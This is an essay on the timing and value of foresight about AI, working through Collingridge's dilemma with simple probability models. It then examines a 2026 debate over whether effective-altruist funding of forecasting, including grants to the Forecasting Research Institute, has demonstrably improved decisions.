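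In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1910, for example, a city could have planned for fewer cars, but hardly anyone knew what cars would do to it. By 1960 the effects were obvious, but people had already bought houses they could reach only by car.

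A simple model shows what this implies about timing. Let t be the fraction of the period that has passed between the invention of a technology and the moment when nobody can change it any more. Suppose that at time t people have a chance t of knowing what to do, and a chance 1 − t of still being able to do it. The chance of success is

t × (1 − t)

The chance of success is highest halfway through, at 25%. If foresight raises the chance of knowing what to do by 20 percentage points, the best moment comes earlier, at t = 0.4, and the chance of success rises to 36% (0.6 × 0.6). The foresight has to be working by then, so people need to invest in it well before the problem is clear.

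If the whole period lasts ten years, that leaves four years to get the foresight working. If it lasts two years, that leaves less than ten months, and a two-year programme would deliver its first forecast too late to change anything. People don't yet know which warnings they will need, so early investment should also go to things that would be useful whatever the problem turns out to be, such as trained staff and a legal right to see company data.

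Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast the social effects of a technology well enough, and recommended keeping it easy to change instead. In the model, this works as well as foresight. Raising the chance of still being able to act by 20 percentage points also gives a 36% chance of success, but the best time to act is t = 0.6, so people can wait longer. For example, a hospital that adopts AI diagnosis could keep enough radiologists to go back to the old system if something went wrong.

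Keeping AI easy to change may be hard, since each company saves money by removing the people and systems it would need to go back. Collingridge's approach still requires good monitoring, even if it needs fewer predictions, because somebody has to notice that a change is needed.

### Does the order of arrival matter more than the date?

Forethought replies that getting a tool even slightly earlier can be valuable. When AI is advancing quickly, a few months could determine whether a protective ability arrives before or after the dangerous one it is meant to counter.

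Suppose a superhuman AI researcher is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 24 months, and a tool that lets rival companies check whether they are all keeping to an agreed pace will be ready in 15 months. The tool has a 37.5% chance of arriving first (9/24). If extra funding makes it ready in 12 months, the chance rises to 50%. For a danger equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, finishing the tool three months sooner would raise the chance by only 1.25 percentage points.

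Although short timelines make slow programmes look hopeless, they make each month saved on a fast programme more valuable, but only if the tool could still arrive before the dangerous AI. If the dangerous AI were certain to arrive within six months, cutting the wait for the tool from 15 months to 12 would achieve nothing.

How much time a funder can save depends on the tool. Forethought thinks it may be only weeks or a few months for the most obviously profitable applications, because companies are already hurrying to build them. For tools that are harder to imagine or sell, it could be many months or even years. A charity could collect the data and find the users in advance, so the tool is ready as soon as AI models are good enough to run it.

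AI might also shorten the work. Forethought expects that once AI does much of the research and programming, strong foresight tools could take much less time to develop. Suppose the eight-year programme needs three years to build software and five to pass laws, establish a track record and win trust. If AI makes the software work ten times as fast and the other five years stay the same, the programme takes 5.3 years and finishes around spring 2032. That would be just in time for Metaculus's October 2032 date, but years too late for the AI Futures Project's.

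Some of the human part could speed up too. An AI system can answer thousands of questions about the next month and have a solid record on them a month later. But a record on events a year ahead takes at least a year to build. People also may not use better software, as the American intelligence agencies' neglect of their prediction market suggests.

Forethought recommends putting early versions of these tools into use where adoption is the main obstacle, even if they aren't very good yet, so that people get used to them and report problems. This is probably the best available way to speed up adoption, although a bad early version could permanently discourage a minister from using them.

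### What could be ready in time?

Foresight projects vary greatly in how long they take, and the quickest need only a company's decision. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published how well its base models predict text and how this has changed over time, and has suggested that others use the measure to track AI progress. OpenAI could do this without waiting for a law, but it also chose what to reveal.

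Recent examples give a rough idea of how long other projects take.

| Intervention | Time taken in a recent case |
|---|---|
| AI forecast of a specific question | Under an hour |
| Survey of an existing expert panel | About 6 weeks from opening the spring 2026 survey to publishing results |
| Voluntary access for outside evaluators | About 9 weeks from Amodei's proposal to OpenAI's agreements |
| Investigation inside a company | 11 weeks for METR's at Anthropic |
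| Disclosure law | About a year from the introduction of California's SB 53 to its taking effect |
| International scientific assessment | 14 months from the Bletchley Park summit to the first full report |
| New permanent institution | 7 years for Finland's parliamentary committee to become permanent |

These cases probably make the work look faster than it usually is, because they all succeeded. Many bills on AI never become law, and some companies would refuse to let investigators in.

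The faster projects also depended on slower ones. The Forecasting Research Institute could survey its experts in six weeks because it had already recruited them for a panel that its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project. METR could finish its investigation in 11 weeks because it had spent years learning to measure AI models and Anthropic already trusted it enough to share internal data.

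A government that wants answers during 2027 would therefore do better to give an existing team access, money and a deadline than to wait for a new agency. For example, it could ask METR or its own AI safety institute to repeat the Anthropic investigation at OpenAI and Google, and ask an existing panel what the results imply. It could start setting up the agency at the same time, in case the crucial decisions come in the 2030s or later.

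## Is the case for foresight self-serving?

The people who recommend spending more on forecasting often work on it themselves. They may believe in the work because they know it best, but they would also lose income, status or an enjoyable hobby if it turned out to be useless. In 2026 suspicion about this conflict of interest became an open dispute on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors have paid for much of the field. Marcus Abramovitch started the dispute with a post called *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026).

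### The charge

Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for about a year, and was still eighth more than two years after he stopped. He has also made a five-figure sum on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. He points out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, so he is arguing against his own interest.

He thinks forecasting's supporters, like blockchain's, start with a tool they already like and look for ways to use it, when they should start with a problem and look for the best tool.

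Abramovitch also argues that the movement has spent enough on forecasting, nearly $100 million by his estimate, that the results should be visible. In other causes, campaigners have got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and the Against Malaria Foundation has saved about 200,000 lives, but he sees hardly any cases in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. His reply to funders who deliberately back long shots is that this only makes sense if they drop the ones that fail.

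He thinks the funding continues because forecasting is fun. In his view, moving a market on an AI question from 57% to 53% is mainly a game, though it feels like improving what the world knows. He estimates that members of the movement have spent thousands of person-years on forecasting.

The comparison with blockchain is the weakest part of Abramovitch's argument. A commenter on LessWrong replied that light bulbs and steam engines also failed for decades before they succeeded, and that a half-developed tool can save years once a problem turns up. The comparison with hens and bednets is also a little unfair, because better decisions are harder to count. But Abramovitch is mostly asking for examples, and a field that exists to improve decisions should be able to give some.

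His criticism is also narrower than foresight in general. He told one reader that he mostly meant prediction markets and Tetlock-style forecasting, where many people each put a number on a well-defined question. Even if he is right, his criticism has little bearing on METR's measurements or the case for letting evaluators into AI companies.

### How much money?

Abramovitch says he added up totals from the spreadsheets of Coefficient Giving, which made most of the grants when it was called Open Philanthropy. Its published records support some of his claims better than others.

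Open Philanthropy granted the Forecasting Research Institute $6.3 million (*Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*) and another $10.1 million (*Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, 2025). Five smaller awards bring the institute's total to about $17.8 million. Open Philanthropy also lists five grants to Metaculus and $550,000 to Sage, which makes forecasting software (*Sage — Software Tools for Forecasting*). Its *Mantic — AI Forecasting Research* lists one grant to Mantic, a start-up, and one to the Swift Centre, which produces forecasts for organisations and trains them to make their own.

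| Organisation | What Abramovitch says it received | Open Philanthropy grants |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Tens of millions of dollars | $17.8 million |
| Metaculus | Millions a year | $11.9 million |
| Mantic | Not mentioned | $0.6 million |
| Sage | Millions | $0.55 million |
| Swift Centre | Millions | $0.2 million |
| Total | | About $31 million |

This total is a minimum, because it leaves out all the money from other funders and other organisations that Open Philanthropy supported, such as the forecasting platforms Hypermind and INFER. But it is less than a third of Abramovitch's estimate. He was also wrong about the Swift Centre. One of its staff replied that it had never received millions in funding and earned most of its income from clients. Abramovitch accepted this and promised to correct the post.

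The total also depends on what counts as forecasting. Open Philanthropy classed the institute's $1.1 million expert panel as work on AI risk (*Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*), along with $532,400 for contests between people and language models (*Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments*). One commenter guessed that forecasting received about $10 million a year of the money available for AI and the long-term future, and only if that included METR and *AI 2027*. Abramovitch thought the figure was closer to $25 million.

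Either sum is small for Coefficient Giving, which directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). A commenter on Abramovitch's post put its Forecasting Fund's grants that year at $15.9 million, less than 1.6% of that total. But a lower cost doesn't answer the complaint. If forecasting has cost $50 million instead of $100 million, it needs to have done only half as much good to be worth the money, and its supporters still have to show that it did that much.

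### The institute's reply

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and founded it with Tetlock and others, replied at length. He began by declaring his interest and said he shared many of Abramovitch's concerns.

His most important claim is about influence that the public can't see, and he can share few of the details. He says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable, advised senior American national-security officials, and informed research at British and American government agencies.

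Outsiders can't check Rosenberg's claim, though it may well be right, and confidentiality is normal in this kind of work. An honest person could easily make such a claim by mistake, since officials often thank people for briefings they then ignore. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the institute has changed an important decision. If its chief executive would be 90% likely to claim influence when it had, and 60% likely when it hadn't, the claim should raise the reader's estimate only to 39%.

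Rosenberg says the institute has shown case studies to its funders in confidence and asked them to judge the impact. That is better than no check, but the funders had already decided the work was worth paying for, so they were partly judging their own decision.

Influence can also do harm. One reader argued that the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made the companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the work had mostly been about biological and cybersecurity risks from AI, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That is fair, but the two groups can agree and both be wrong, as they were about AI's test scores in 2022.

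The public evidence is easier to check but shows less. The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and reports from the research organisation RAND cite the institute's work, as do *The Economist* and *The New York Times*. The institute has also presented to the Congressional Budget Office and the British government's science department. The citations show that people who write for policymakers find the research credible, but not that any policymaker did anything differently.

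Rosenberg gives one example of a forecast that seems to have influenced a funder, and outsiders can partly trace it. The institute's 2022 tournament correctly predicted that AI would soon do so well on most existing tests that they would no longer be informative. He says this partly inspired Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better tests, and that the funder's public announcement cites the tournament.

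This example is also awkward because the decision-maker was the institute's main funder. The institute later received $100,000 through a call for tests of AI on real-world tasks, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark*, and the $532,400 for Metaculus came from a call with the same description. Rosenberg probably means this call. Nothing about this was improper, and the money helped pay for useful tests of AI forecasters. But persuading a long-standing supporter of forecasting to fund more research doesn't show that a forecasting group can influence a minister.

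Rosenberg is more convincing about the institute's failings. He says its impact has been far from what he had long dreamed of. Typical experts and superforecasters have disappointed him by underestimating AI progress, and he thinks the institute would be much more useful if it could identify whom to trust. The detailed research needed to explain its forecasts often doesn't exist. And so few of its experts expect transformative AI soon that it hasn't been able to run a proper contest between their view and the view that progress will be more gradual. He says he is uncertain whether the institute's research will have enough impact.

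### Better examples

Some of the clearest examples of useful forecasts come from outside AI. A researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of experimental results, says she would no longer run an experiment without using such forecasts to decide how many participants she needs. If forecasters expect a small effect, she needs a larger sample to detect it. She uses the forecasts to make a specific decision, and wasted experiments cost money.

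She also answered Abramovitch's suggestion that it would be more useful to ask three smart people. In her group's working paper, averaging people's forecasts reduced the mean squared error by about 60%, and further small adjustments reduced the remaining error by another 60%, leaving about 16% of the original. Five forecasters were enough for much of the gain from averaging. So Abramovitch's alternative may work quite well, but people learned how well it works, and how to improve on it, from research on forecasting.

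The Swift Centre offers its paying clients as evidence that its work is useful. Its representative says it has worked with leading AI companies and is advising a British minister's team on a central policy. Payment is better evidence of usefulness than a citation, because the client has to spend money to get the forecast. But a client may pay mostly for reassurance, or so that it can say it consulted experts.

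Another commenter says research on how hard it would be to grow meat from cells moved millions of dollars towards better ways of helping animals, such as campaigns against cages. Abramovitch asks for cases like this, but someone else in the discussion doubts that the research moved people in the right direction.

### What kind of forecasting is worth paying for?

Many commenters took a position between Abramovitch's and Rosenberg's. A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that has made many forecasting grants, agreed that forecasting has more prestige in the movement than the evidence supports. But he thought it was too early to call the work a failure, and that people were confusing several kinds of work. Some grants pay for research into accuracy, some for new platforms that spread forecasting, some for helping influential institutions adopt it, and some for forecasts that anyone can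 use.

He would not spend much more on improving accuracy, because he knows of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%. A difference that small wouldn't change most decisions. In the earlier example of the possibly dangerous AI system, the company should delay if the chance of danger is above 10%, so a change from 63% to 65% makes no difference, while a change from 8% to 12% does. But forecasters' errors about AI, such as the superforecasters' error about Olympiad gold, have been much bigger than two percentage points, so research into them could still change plans.

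The same commenter thinks institutions benefit mainly from the process of making forecasts, because people have to ask precise questions, state their disagreements openly and revisit their estimates as events unfold. He heard this from almost everyone he interviewed before a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. The claim is plausible, but it makes the value of forecasting harder to test, because supporters could defend the practice even when nobody uses the forecasts.

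Rosenberg wants people to judge the institute against think tanks and organisations that publish data as a public service, whose benefits are also spread thinly over many readers. This seems a fairer comparison than bednets. Someone who rejects forecasting because its influence is hard to trace should be equally sceptical of most policy research. But Rosenberg admits that most evaluations he has seen of such research disappointed him, so the comparison mainly shows that forecasting is not unusual in lacking proof.

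The field has a weaker case for needing more time than the institute does, since the institute had existed for only a little over three years. American intelligence agencies had a well-tested forecasting method by 2015 but made almost no use of it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agreed that the record of Tetlock-style forecasting wasn't great, though he expects it to become more useful as powerful AI gets closer. He prefers longer investigations such as *AI 2027*, which he values more for new ways of thinking than for the numbers. He still runs a yearly survey of AI forecasts, to show how fast AI is progressing compared with expectations and to find out whose predictions are most accurate. Setting up the 2026 edition took him 18 hours and his helpers perhaps 20 to 60 more, and he considered it borderline whether the survey was worth even that much time. Abramovitch, in contrast, expects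 *AI 2027* to discredit warnings about AI when its boldest predictions fail.

Much of this advice favours the kind of work the adviser does for a living. Rosenberg, who runs a research institute, defends research. The Swift Centre's representative, whose organisation sells applied forecasting, thinks too much money has gone to research and platforms and too little to application. Lifland, who writes scenarios, prefers them. This pattern doesn't show that their jobs have distorted their views, since each may have chosen the work because they already believed in it. But it is a reason not to settle the matter by counting opinions.

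### Why did the Forecasting Fund close?

Open Philanthropy had made forecasting grants since 2015, and it made forecasting a separate cause in 2023. It said in the launch announcement that the main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions, including by getting more decision-makers to adopt forecasting. The Forecasting Fund became inactive on 30 March 2026, but Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for transformative AI.

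Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure, either on the fund's page or in February, when it told applicants for its AI forecasting grants that it was winding the fund down. People on both sides could easily read too much into the closure. The funder may have concluded that forecasting wasn't working, but it could also have reorganised its teams or decided that forecasts of AI belonged with its other work on AI.

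The closure has practical effects whatever the reason. QURI, a small group that builds forecasting tools, has largely stopped new work. In a discussion under *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, one of its members said that fundraising had been difficult and that the only two funders particularly interested in such work had both closed fairly quickly. The other was the Future Fund, which ended because the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, so its closure is not evidence for or against forecasting.

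Funders still plan to support AI forecasting. EA Funds says its new Transformative AI Fund will cover forecasting, and Abramovitch expects Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million a year on it in 2026 and 2027. One commenter thought the change would make the grants more useful, because forecasters will now have to compete with other work on the same problem. A fund for AI risk can choose an alignment project over even the best forecasting project, which a fund only for forecasting can't do.

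### Do the advocates' interests make them wrong?

Abramovitch told Rosenberg that it is hard to convince someone of something when their job depends on not believing it. Abramovitch advised people who work in forecasting to assume that they overrate its value. This is good advice for them, but others can't use it to judge whether forecasting works, because people who profit from a claim are sometimes right, as when a drug company says that its drug works.

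Self-interest matters most when other people have to take a claim on trust. It should hardly affect anyone's view of ForecastBench, because outsiders can examine the questions, forecasts and outcomes. But it should make people much more careful about Rosenberg's claim to have influenced officials, since he selected the cases, judged their importance and can't publish them. METR takes no payments from AI companies for its work, but one commenter believed that they pay the institute for some of its forecasts. If so, the institute has another reason to think its advice made those companies safer.

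Another useful check is whether advocates publish results that hurt them. The institute has done this for accuracy, for example by reporting how badly superforecasters had underestimated AI. It has not published a similar account of its influence, such as a list of clients who paid for forecasts and then ignored them.

Critics can be biased too. Someone who gave up an absorbing game may be too ready to decide it was worthless, and a donor who cares mainly about animals or malaria would like the money to go to those causes. Abramovitch's charge deserves attention whatever his motives, because hardly anyone has produced the evidence he asks for.

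### A fair test

In a fair test, either side could lose. A funder such as Coefficient Giving could run one on its own grants, since its staff already predict how their grants will turn out.

Before seeing any forecast, the staff would write down what they planned to do about each application and what would change their minds. They would then randomly assign the applications to three groups. They would receive forecasts for the first group, the opinions of three knowledgeable colleagues for the second, at the same cost, and nothing extra for the third. The second group matters because Abramovitch doubts that forecasts beat a few good conversations, and a test without it might only show that any second opinion helps.

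Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 100 applications, and that staff change their original plan in 10% of cases after talking to colleagues and in 25% after reading forecasts. Luck would rarely produce a gap that large. If the figures were 10% and 14%, luck could easily explain the gap, and the funder would need about 1,000 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. A small trial that found no difference would therefore rule out Rosenberg's more ambitious hopes, but not a modest benefit.

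Forecasts could change a funder's decisions without improving them. A year later, outside assessors who didn't know which applications had come with forecasts could judge how well the funded projects had done. This would show whether the forecasts had helped the funder pick projects that met their own goals, but not whether a grant had made a catastrophe less likely.

Assessors could also examine confidential work, much as METR examined Anthropic's private data. If the institute gave them a complete list of 40 projects for governments and companies, they could read the documents, interview the officials and publish only the totals. They might report that a forecast changed a decision in 4 projects, that it may have contributed to a change in 11, and that nothing changed in the other 25. They would need the complete list because an organisation that described only the 4 successes would look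 far more influential than it was.

Supporters and critics of forecasting should agree in advance what result would count as success. One supporter complained that critics never say how much impact would be enough. A critic suggested counting only the decisions that forecasts determined, not those they merely informed, which is strict but at least clear. Think tanks could go through the same process, so that funders could see what each kind of research achieves for the money.

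The researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform says she is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions in her own field. The trial may not tell funders much about AI, where some of the most important decisions, such as a company's rules for releasing a dangerous model, are made too rarely for a trial. In those cases, the company could write down its draft rules before seeing any forecasts, then show an outside assessor both the draft and the final version. The assessor would know whether the rules had changed, but couldn't be sure that the forecasts had caused every change.
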